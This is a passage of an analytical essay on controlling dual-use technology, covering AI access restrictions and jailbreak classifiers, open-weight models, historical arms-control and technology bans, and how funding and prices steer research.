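The government lifted the controls on June 30 and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then, the company had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. An order that applies to a whole model takes away its useful abilities along with the dangerous ones, so people who used Fable 5 for finance, science or programming lost it for nearly three weeks because of a dispute about cybersecurity.

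Restricted release was also becoming more common. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### What open-weight models do to access rules

Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, so its developer can't withdraw it or decide who uses it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open models tended to trail closed ones by six to twelve months. In cybersecurity, the gap has since been shorter on at least one measure. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

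This delay limits how long an access rule can protect anyone. Suppose vetted defenders get a new model today and an open model matches it in five months. A software company that needs three months to find and fix its flaws will finish two months before the open model arrives, but one that needs nine months will be exposed for four. Restricting access is therefore more useful when defenders use the time well, and vetting them quickly can matter as much as keeping others out.

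A restriction becomes less useful as open models catch up, but it still hinders legitimate users as much as before. Once an open model can answer a question about viruses, refusing to answer it mostly inconveniences people who obey the rules. A company can respond by relaxing its restrictions on older abilities and keeping them on abilities that open models still lack. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, works partly this way. Its first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models, so the same jailbreak would be rated less serious as those tools improve.

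An advantage of filtering and removable modules is that their effect persists after the weights are released. A developer could train a model with a virology module, keep the full version for vetted laboratories and publish the weights without the module. The published model would be less useful to an attacker even if nobody monitored its use. But this works only if the developers of other capable open models do the same, since otherwise anyone who wants the missing ability can download a model that has it.

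## Treaties and bans that tried to keep a dangerous use apart from a useful one

For a century, governments have depended on each other's restraint, much as AI developers do. They wanted nuclear electricity without nuclear weapons and vaccines without germ warfare, and each needed some assurance that the others weren't cheating. Their successes and failures show when deliberately separating a dangerous use from a useful one has worked.

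### What inspectors need to see

A technology is *dual use* if it has both civilian and military uses, or both beneficial and harmful ones. Nearly every technology is dual use to some degree, so the label doesn't predict whether a treaty will work. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two more specific properties do. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

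Both properties matter because a government that joins an arms treaty wants to catch cheats without giving away its own secrets. Spies can often tell a battleship from a cargo ship by its guns and armour, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors. Neither spies nor satellites can show what a nuclear plant is making, so inspectors have to go inside. Integration determines how much else they will see there. In a drone factory, for example, they might learn about the power systems of many other military and commercial drones.

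If a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely used, a treaty needs intrusive inspections that governments are unlikely to accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". They tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and split some of them into periods because their properties changed, which made 29 cases. The table counts the cases in which states reached any agreement:

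| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | 2 of 2 | 16 of 16 |
| Military use hard to distinguish | 3 of 6 | 1 of 5 |

By these counts, distinguishability predicts agreements very well. Integration seems to affect what kind of agreement states reach more than whether they reach one. With widely used technologies such as aircraft and tanks, states relied on their own intelligence gathering or restricted where inspectors could go. The difference between three of six and one of five could easily be due to chance.

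Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 cases strongly support their theory and that none contradicts it. That is probably too generous, because they scored the technologies knowing how the negotiations had ended. For instance, they count the lack of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, but the lack of one on hypersonic vehicles as neutral. The existence of an agreement is also a weak test, because victors imposed three of the 16 agreements in the top right cell on defeated countries, and many others only capped the number of weapons.

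### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Most power reactors run on uranium in which about 3% to 5% of the atoms are uranium-235, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to either level. Reactors also create plutonium, which can be used in a bomb after a reprocessing plant extracts it from the used fuel. An American government report concluded in 1946 that the bomb and peaceful nuclear technology required the same industry.

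Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them but kept the right to build reactors and enrich uranium. In return, they let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check how they used their nuclear material. Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted inspections because nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector at a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but they did not mention any wider military risk.

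Researchers disagree about how closely nuclear power and nuclear weapons are linked. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists raised the likelihood. Gartzke and Kroenig report a similar finding about technical aid from the IAEA, which also carries out nuclear inspections.

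*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) looked at power reactors instead of agreements and found that they had little effect on proliferation. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had a power reactor, finished or under construction, and never pursued a bomb. Only Argentina had a working power reactor before it started a weapons programme, and scholars doubt that it ever wanted the bomb.

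From 1954 to 2000, a country with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a nuclear weapons programme in a given year, compared with 0.25% for other countries. When Miller also counted reactors under construction, the chance was higher for countries with reactors, at 0.51% compared with 0.20% for the rest. These percentages come from only 15 programme starts. One was in a country with a working reactor, so one more would have doubled the 0.17%. After adjusting for wealth and industry, Miller estimated that having a reactor, whether working or under construction, multiplied the odds by 1.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect, while basic industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven.

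Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. They could gain knowledge without the scrutiny and dependence on foreign fuel that a reactor brings.

Miller's evidence suggests that this scrutiny matters. When a country pursuing a bomb had power reactors, American intelligence underestimated its programme in 15% of assessments, compared with 52% when it had none. The United States imposed sanctions in 29% of the years in which a country with power reactors was pursuing a bomb, and in 9% of such years for other countries. The scrutiny also led to more overestimates, which made up 48% of assessments when the country had power reactors and 15% when it didn't. A reactor therefore seems to make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder to pursue, because governments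 have worked for decades to make it so.

Suppliers have also tried to keep enrichment rare. When Miller was writing, 31 countries produced nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A country that imports its fuel knows it could lose the supply. But Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) describes research by R. Scott Kemp, who found that 14 countries had acquired gas centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp concluded that access to technology had stopped being a real constraint by the 1980s. If so, some other restraint must help explain why only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Alliances may be one, since Gartzke and Kroenig also report evidence that countries have less reason to build a bomb when a nuclear power promises to defend them.

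These controls depend on continued political support. A planned nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia would not stop the Saudis from enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*. The agreement also omits the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and which more than 140 states have in place. The Arms Control Association (2026) argues in *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Makes Solving the Iranian Nuclear Challenge Much Harder* that this omission will give Iran a reason to refuse the protocol as well. In October, the IAEA was already unable to account for 440 kilograms of Iran's uranium, according to Kossaify (2026), in *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*.

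### Rockets became easier to tell apart, and satellites harder

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their numbers of long-range missiles. American satellites had already found the main Soviet space facilities, but the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviets refused.

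By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets had become less alike. Armed forces were putting missiles in hardened underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and still launched from well-known sites above ground. American intelligence analysts could easily tell the two apart in a 1971 estimate. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and in 1972 and 1979 the American and Soviet governments agreed to limit their missiles while continuing to launch spacecraft.

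Engineers built different rockets because the two jobs had come to need different machines. Negotiators took advantage of this separation but did not cause it. The treaties capped missile numbers without ending missile development. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge other reasons for the agreements, such as the fright of the Cuban missile crisis and the growing balance between the two arsenals.

The failure to ban weapons against satellites is better evidence for their theory, because it involved the same governments at about the same time. In 1967 states had agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, and they relied on their own intelligence to check compliance. But during the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration concluded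 in 1984 that a ban would need inspections, and that these could reveal too much about other American military and civilian uses of space. Talks failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Hostility between the two governments can't fully explain this, because they signed missile treaties in 1979 and 1987.

### Biology and the secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but allows research for peaceful purposes. Civilian biology flourished under it, partly because the treaty put almost no burden on laboratories. But the treaty also had no inspectors, so it did little to stop anyone determined to cheat.

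The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially made vaccines and other medical products. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

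The theory would predict this for a technology in the dead zone. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can switch quickly between the two. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because inspections might expose military and commercial secrets.

But chemical weapons are a problem for the theory. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and modern biological technology the same scores. In both, military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and there are few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet they place biology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it, which happens to match the outcomes. States agreed to ban chemical weapons, with intrusive inspections, in 1993, after industry had secured protection for its trade secrets. If both technologies belonged in the dead zone, the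 bottom row of the table above would be two of five and two of six, and integration would make almost no difference.

The convention may partly explain why there have been few biological weapons programmes since 1975. Sandberg thinks a strong taboo has helped limit their spread. But many armed forces may also have seen little use for a weapon that is slow, hard to aim and dangerous to their own side. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, before there was a treaty.

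### Ozone-destroying chemicals and their substitutes

Some bans work because users can keep the benefit without the harm. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used as refrigerants and spray-can propellants. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would break down high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light.

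Few attempts to separate a dangerous use from a useful one have worked as well as the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Governments first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, then tightened the target. Rich countries had to stop almost all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The world has since eliminated about 99% of the substances the treaty controls, while refrigeration has kept spreading.

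Industry had good reason to cooperate. A few companies made most CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, could expect to sell the replacements. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Many of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down as well.

Vaynman and Volpe study only weapons, but the ozone case suggests that their theory leaves out an important way to check compliance without inspections. CFCs had many uses, so inspecting every factory would have been costly and intrusive, but scientists could detect cheating by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards.

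### Editing patients and editing embryos

The gene-editing tool CRISPR can change DNA in a patient's blood cells or in an embryo, but only the change to an embryo can be passed on to later generations. Most governments that have considered the question encourage editing patients' blood cells and forbid pregnancies from edited embryos. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited such pregnancies, and that no country explicitly permitted them.

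Gene editing to treat patients has advanced anyway. In late 2023, Britain and then the United States approved Casgevy, the first CRISPR therapy, for sickle-cell disease. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos, and a third child was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and no other researcher has publicly confirmed such a birth.

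The bans have separated the two uses, but the abilities behind them still advance together. A more precise editing tool for patients may also work better in embryos, so medical progress makes the forbidden use more feasible. He Jiankui's secret work also shows that one small team can break the rules before anyone notices.

Low demand may explain much of the restraint. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can have embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Editing is also still risky, and a mistake could affect every cell of a child. Sandberg likewise attributes the success of bans on human cloning to a lack of demand. The rules on edited embryos will be harder to maintain if editing becomes safe and offers parents something that choosing between embryos can't.

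### Encryption

The same mathematics protects bank transfers and spies' messages. The United States wanted its own companies to have strong encryption without giving it to foreign governments and criminals, so until 1996 it regulated strong encryption exports as munitions. The only products companies could easily export were weakened ones, usually with 40-bit keys.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one such key in eight days using idle time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values, far too many to search this way.

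The controls could not keep strong encryption inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. The rules did not cover printed books, so supporters published the code as a book, which people abroad scanned. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. Sandberg attributes the failure to the ease of moving code and the growth of online trade.

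The policy may still have delayed strong encryption in ordinary products by several years, which an intelligence agency might regard as a success. But it also harmed legitimate uses of encryption, because American companies had to sell weaker products abroad and many websites kept supporting the old, weak keys long after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some browsers into using those keys.

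| Case | Restriction | Dangerous use | Useful use | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Weapons banned for most states since 1968, with inspections | Nine countries have the bomb | About 30 countries use nuclear power | Alliances, sanctions |
| Rockets | Limits on missiles from 1972 | Capped, not abolished | Space launches continued | Designs had already diverged |
| Biology | Weapons banned since 1975, without inspections | Large secret Soviet programme | Grew freely | Limited military value |
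| CFCs | Phased out from 1987 | About 99% eliminated | Refrigeration kept spreading | Affordable substitutes |
| Gene editing | Most countries with rules ban edited pregnancies | Three known births | First CRISPR therapy in 2023 | Low demand, safety risks |
| Encryption | US export limits until 2000 | Spread abroad | Weaker products | Code is easy to copy |

### How much the cases can prove

These cases are not a random sample, and a ban can look effective because it forbids something few people want. Sandberg's list of successes, for example, includes the 1977 ban on hostile weather modification, a technology that had never worked reliably. Suppose governments ban 20 technologies, including 15 with no eager buyers and five that are very profitable. If all 15 unwanted technologies disappear but only one of the profitable ones does, the bans have a success rate of 80% overall but only 20%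 for profitable technologies.

AI Impacts, a research group co-founded by Katja Grace, has therefore looked for technologies that people gave up despite a strong incentive to pursue them. Grace argues that such restraint is common enough that slowing AI would not be a radical idea. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated:

- *Geoengineering*, the deliberate alteration of the climate, could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
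- *Nuclear power* could have been worth $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year in the countries that turned away from it.
- *Vaccine challenge trials*, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, could have saved $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

These estimates are rough, but they are large enough to refute the idea that people always pursue whatever is valuable. They are weaker evidence about technologies that are profitable for their developers. Nearly all the benefit of a cooler climate would go to people other than whoever paid for it, so no company has given up a trillion dollars in profit. An ethics board that blocks a risky trial doesn't bear the harm from a slower vaccine. An AI company, in contrast, can charge its users directly.

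A commenter on the online essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* similarly objects to comparing AI with nuclear power. A company can train and release an AI system within a year and may break even a few years later, so the economic benefits of AI are easier to realise than those of a reactor. Policymakers may therefore find less support for strict rules on AI.

But restrictions can themselves cause low demand. Nielsen suggests that opponents of nuclear power stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without a formal ban, by making them too expensive to develop. Years later, those designs may look as if they never had much commercial potential. Researchers who discount every case with low demand could therefore miss bans and protests that worked by reducing it.

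Failures are also easier to notice than successes. Everyone can see that people still share files illegally and take banned drugs, but hardly anyone thinks about a product that companies never developed. Secrecy causes the opposite error by hiding failures. In 1978 a researcher could reasonably have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because the anthrax leak had not yet happened. A longer list of cases won't correct either error unless researchers also look for abandoned projects and hidden violations.

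It is also hard to tell whether a ban has prevented a technology's use or only delayed it. The known births from edited embryos happened less than a decade ago, so it is too early to say that the bans have prevented the practice. A better measure would compare when a technology spread with when experts would have expected it to spread without a ban. Researchers could estimate the expected date from regions with different rules, or from similar technologies that nobody restricted, but they can't do this for a treaty that covers nearly every country.

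Even with these limits, the cases support part of Sandberg's view of when bans work. On this view, bans tend to succeed when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can make and enforce the decision, and to fail when small groups can develop it cheaply, incentives are strong and many parties are involved. Most nuclear programmes need visible plants, while encryption needs only a computer. CFCs fit less well, because many people wanted them. Their ban succeeded largely because users could switch to substitutes.

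### The two tests applied to AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike from outside, since any sign of their purpose will be in the code. Inspectors would need access to their inner workings to check compliance with a treaty. But armed forces and companies are also building AI into many other products, so an inspector who examined one system might learn about others. Governments would probably refuse that access, even if they all wanted a limit.

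Computer chips are easier to observe than code because somebody has to manufacture and ship them. Nielsen points to the Dutch company ASML, which has an effective monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips. In 2018 the United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China, and restrictions were still in place in 2024. People in the industry told Nielsen that the machines are surprisingly hard to replicate, and Nielsen thinks it might take well over a decade. The machines can't be sent over the internet and come from one supplier, so they are much easier to control than encryption was.

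But counting chips doesn't show what people do with them. The same chips can train a model for a hospital or for an army, so a limit on chips would slow AI as a whole rather than separate its dangerous uses from its useful ones. Vaynman and Volpe leave components such as microprocessors out of their study, but say most of the technologies they excluded would also count as hard to distinguish and widely used.

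One proposal is that governments regulate behaviour instead of trying to limit what AI systems can do. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 is a precedent, since it banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their possession. Use on a battlefield was much easier to observe than production in a factory. But other governments can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

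## Funding and prices: how far money changes which technology comes first

Companies gave up CFCs more readily because they could profit from the substitutes. Expected profit also influences what researchers work on when there is no ban, so a government can try to change the order in which technologies arrive by subsidising one and taxing another. Economists call their theory of how prices, subsidies and past research steer invention *directed technical change*.

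### How expected profit steers research

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, modelled an economy that makes everything from two inputs, one clean and one dirty. Each period, every scientist chooses whether to improve the machines that make the clean input or those that make the dirty one. A scientist who succeeds earns a profit from the better machine. The choice depends on this ratio:

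profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = relative chance of success × price effect × market size effect × existing technology

The price effect favours the more backward technology, because its product is scarcer and sells for more. The market size effect favours the technology that employs more workers, since they need more machines. Past inventions favour the more advanced technology, because inventors build on them and because making a good machine 10% better is worth more than doing the same to a poor one.

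Which effects win depends on how easily buyers can replace one input with the other. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, ε. If ε is 4, a 1% rise in the relative price of the dirty input cuts its use by about 4% compared with the clean one. The inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When scientists are equally likely to succeed in either field and each improvement is small, the ratio simplifies to:

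relative profit ≈ (level of clean technology ÷ level of dirty technology)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here α is the share of production costs that goes to machines. With α at one third, clean research would earn these multiples of the profit from dirty research:

| Level of clean technology | Close substitutes (ε = 4) | Complements (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the dirty level | 0.25 | 1.26 |
| Four-fifths | 0.64 | 1.08 |
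| Equal | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter higher | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Double | 4 | 0.79 |

Suppose clean and dirty inputs are close substitutes and clean technology starts at half the level of dirty technology. Clean research then earns a quarter as much as dirty research, so scientists improve the dirty machines and the gap widens. To reverse this, a government has to make clean research about four times as rewarding. Clean technology needs less subsidy as it catches up. Once it is ahead, scientists keep working on it for the profit alone, so a temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect.

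Even a temporary subsidy may have to last a long time. If it makes clean technology improve by 2% a year while dirty technology stands still, closing the gap takes about 35 years. At 7% a year, it takes about ten. Waiting means the subsidy must last longer, because dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime. If both technologies improve at the same rate when scientists work on them, each year of delay adds about a year of subsidy.

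When two technologies are complements rather than substitutes, buyers need both, so the less advanced one holds back the other. Improving it is therefore more profitable, and scientists move to it without a subsidy. Once it catches up, they divide their time between the two. A temporary subsidy can change when this happens, but not how scientists divide their time in the long run. In the model, if clean and dirty inputs are complements, the economy can't grow for long without using more of the dirty input, so preventing an environmental disaster requires stopping growth.

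In the case in between, the inputs are substitutes but not close ones. If ε is 1.2, a subsidy can move every scientist to clean research, but use of the dirty input still grows by about 0.4% a year when clean technology improves by 2% a year, because the economy gets richer and buys more of both inputs. Preventing a disaster then requires a permanent policy. Even with close substitutes, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a carbon tax to reduce pollution now and a subsidy to redirect research, because a tax alone would have to be excessively high to do both.

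### What the theory assumes about coupling

The model has a fixed number of scientists, so anyone who moves to clean research leaves dirty research. If half of them work on each and a tenth of all scientists then switch to clean research, clean technology advances 20% faster and dirty technology 20% slower, which is a coupling strength of −1. Competition for researchers can therefore separate the pace of two technologies. This effect would be weaker in AI if companies can hire from other fields, or if AI systems take over much of the research.

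The main version of the model also assumes that progress in dirty technology doesn't help clean technology. This assumption is reasonable for coal and solar power, and the results still hold if the two share a limited amount of knowledge. It is harder to defend for AI, because safety research needs capable models to study and may also make them more useful. Safety and capabilities research therefore share knowledge, like the linked fields in the patent growth equation.

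General AI and its safeguards are probably complements for the companies that sell AI. When Anthropic could not offer Claude Fable 5 without blocking most biology requests, it had a commercial reason to build better classifiers. The theory predicts that companies will pay for safeguards when the lack of them limits sales. But a company gains little by preventing harm to people who are not its customers, so it will probably invest less in safeguards than the public would want.

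Narrow AI systems are closer to substitutes for general models, at least for tasks such as predicting protein shapes. General models already attract most of the money, so the theory suggests that a push for narrow systems should come early and be large. But general models can operate narrow ones, so subsidizing narrow systems might make general models more useful without drawing researchers away from work on general models.

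### Fuel prices and car patents

Cars are a good test of the theory because electric and petrol cars do much the same job. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues) compared companies' patents across 80 countries over several decades. It counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars as clean and those on internal combustion engines as dirty. Companies that faced higher fuel prices, including tax, tended to patent more clean technology and less dirty technology.

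Past research mattered too. Companies with a history of clean patents tended to keep producing them, as did companies exposed to other firms' clean research, and the same was true of dirty patents. According to the theory, a temporary push has lasting effects only if research reinforces itself in this way. The pattern also means a carmaker with a century of engine experience will be slow to change direction. Aghion and colleagues used their results to simulate how far carbon taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty.

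The study counts patents, and a patent may never lead to a car that anyone buys. Countries that tax fuel heavily may also support electric cars in other ways, which would make fuel prices look more influential than they are. But Acemoglu and colleagues describe research that found a similar pattern in air conditioners, which mainly became cheaper while energy prices were stable and more efficient after the oil price rises of the 1970s.

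Fuel prices are a convenient way to influence the relative pace of technologies because a petrol tax affects petrol cars but not electric ones. AI has no obvious equivalent, because a tax or limit on computer chips would affect both useful and dangerous work. A subsidy can be more selective, because a funder can require a particular kind of work in return.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

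Scientists want extra money to work on topics further from their previous research. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Most NIH grants go to scientists who propose their own topics, but the agency also sets aside money for particular ones, typically $2 million to $3 million per competition. Myers used software to measure how similar each competition's goals were to each scientist's earlier publications, then estimated the extra money scientists wanted from their choices about where to apply.

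Scientists required a fourfold increase in expected funding to change their topic by one standard deviation. The estimate in an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), was an extra $1 million a year.

An appendix by Myers shows how small such a change is. In its example, a virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys and could now test a dengue vaccine in them. Persuading this scientist to work instead on a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would take about four times the money. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) estimates that a 30% change of topic would cost roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant.

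Whether scientists applied for a funding competition depended far more on how close their work was to its topic than on the amount offered. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a competition's topic had about 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile of similarity. This suggests that a funder should look for scientists already working on related topics before trying to persuade others to switch.

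Winning a targeted grant changed what scientists produced. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the grant's goals. Both effects faded after four to five years.

This is consistent with the theory that a temporary push can have a lasting effect, because the theory requires a push large enough to bring the whole technology close to its rival. A grant to one laboratory doesn't change the rest of the market, so when the money runs out, the scientist's old topic is still more rewarding.

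The estimates may not apply to AI. A biologist may own equipment worth hundreds of thousands of dollars that is useless for another topic, while a machine-learning researcher can often change topics on the same computers. NIH staff said they use targeted grants partly to fill neglected areas, so scientists may already have disliked some of these topics, which would make them seem less willing to change topics than they usually are. Myers also studied people with established careers. Students who have not yet specialised should be cheaper to attract, though they take years to train.

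Although it is expensive to get scientists to switch topics, Myers found that those who pursue targeted grants may be productive enough to more than make up for the extra expense.

### America's limits on stem-cell funding

Governments can also try to hold back research by refusing to pay for it. Human embryonic stem cells can grow into almost any tissue, but creating a new line normally means destroying an embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could support research only on cell lines that already existed. The policy did not restrict private or state funding, but a laboratory that combined such funding with federal money had to keep the work physically separate.

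Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* by tracking later papers that cited 16 important stem-cell papers from 1998 to 2000. They compared American papers with foreign ones, before and after the policy. As a control, they made the same comparison for RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field had also begun with an American breakthrough in 1998, but the policy did not affect it.

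American stem-cell output fell sharply compared with the rest of the world and then recovered:

| Period | American output, compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |
| 2007 alone | No statistically clear difference |

Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, while those elsewhere recovered only partly. Rich universities could replace the federal money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. The policy also had no visible effect after 2001 on the number of papers American scientists wrote with colleagues abroad.

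The size of the initial fall needs careful interpretation. Output was already 51% below the expected level in 2001, too soon for most projects begun after August to appear in print. Furman and colleagues attribute this partly to uncertainty about what the new president would do. The comparison with other countries also exaggerates any loss caused by work moving abroad. If American and foreign laboratories each produced 100 papers and ten of the American projects then moved overseas, American output would fall by 10%, but the ratio of American to foreign output would fall by 18%. World output would not change.

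*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) examined publications up to 2010 and found no significant overall decline. American scientists took part in 34% of papers on embryonic stem cells, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. The two studies can be reconciled because only 42 of the 1,847 stem-cell papers appeared in the five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so a slump in 2002 and 2003 barely affects the total for the decade.

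State governments filled much of the gap, providing $250 million in 2007, nearly three times what the NIH spent on this research in fiscal 2008. Their grants arrived too late to explain the start of the recovery, however. The policy had more effect on the work it targeted, the creation of new cell lines. American scientists lost ground there, but that work made up less than a tenth of publications.

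Legal limits seem to have had a larger effect than the American funding rule. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, Japan and Italy, as constrained by law or strong cultural norms. These countries took part in 11% of papers on embryonic stem cells but 28% of papers on other stem cells. Countries with flexible rules took part in 54% and 43%, respectively. The pattern fits the idea that a rule covering every funder is harder to get around, though scientists in the constrained countries may have been less interested in embryonic stem cells for the same cultural reasons that produced the laws. Interviews in China, India and Brazil suggest that reluctance elsewhere also encouraged newcomers, who saw a chance to lead.

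### Paying for speed

Covid vaccines show that money can greatly speed up a technology when the science is nearly ready. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine less than eleven months later. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years.

The United States committed more than $10 billion to Covid vaccines in 2020. Much of it paid companies to build production lines and make doses before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked. Companies normally wait for trial results, because most candidates fail and they would lose the investment. The government took on that risk, so companies could start manufacturing before testing was finished. Pfizer took no American money for development, but in July 2020 the government ordered 100 million doses from it for $1.95 billion, payable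 if regulators approved the vaccine. The order guaranteed Pfizer a buyer, so it worked through the market size effect.

Money was only part of the reason Covid-19 vaccines arrived quickly. Researchers had worked on messenger RNA vaccines for decades and had already learned from a related virus how to stabilise the protein that the vaccines copy. The virus was also spreading so fast that trials quickly recorded enough infections to compare the vaccinated with the unvaccinated. By contrast, governments and charities have spent more than $10 billion on an HIV vaccine since 2000, and nobody has produced one that regulators would approve. HIV mutates quickly and hides in the body's own cells, and more factories would not solve either problem.

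Solar power took longer but is closer to the lasting change that the theory predicts. Adjusted for inflation, solar panels cost about $106 per watt in 1976 and about $0.38 in 2019. Starting in 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity, which created a market large enough for manufacturers to invest and learn from experience. In many places, new solar plants now compete without such guarantees. Falling prices caused some of the market's growth rather than resulting from it, so the guarantees don't explain the whole decline. But they began when solar power was still far too expensive to compete without help.

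### When withdrawing money works

Sandberg preferred speeding up protective technology because that needs only one willing sponsor, while holding a technology back requires everyone to abstain. The evidence is stronger for the claim about holding technology back. American stem-cell research recovered because other sponsors stepped in, but a willing sponsor has not been enough to produce an HIV vaccine. Money speeds up a technology fairly reliably when the main obstacles are risk, scale or the lack of a buyer, but much less reliably when nobody knows how to solve the scientific problem.

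A delay can still be useful. American stem-cell research took several years to recover, and a defence might mature in that time. But that delay occurred in one country, in a field where few companies had much to sell. General AI has many investors in several countries, so losing any one of them would probably cause a shorter delay or none.

Cutting funding is more likely to stop a technology if nobody else wants to pay for it, which is often true of protective technologies. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. A company can't earn much from a vaccine against a disease that isn't yet spreading, so private investors have little reason to take over such projects. A government that cuts research budgets evenly could therefore slow protective technologies more than the profitable ones they are meant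 to protect against.

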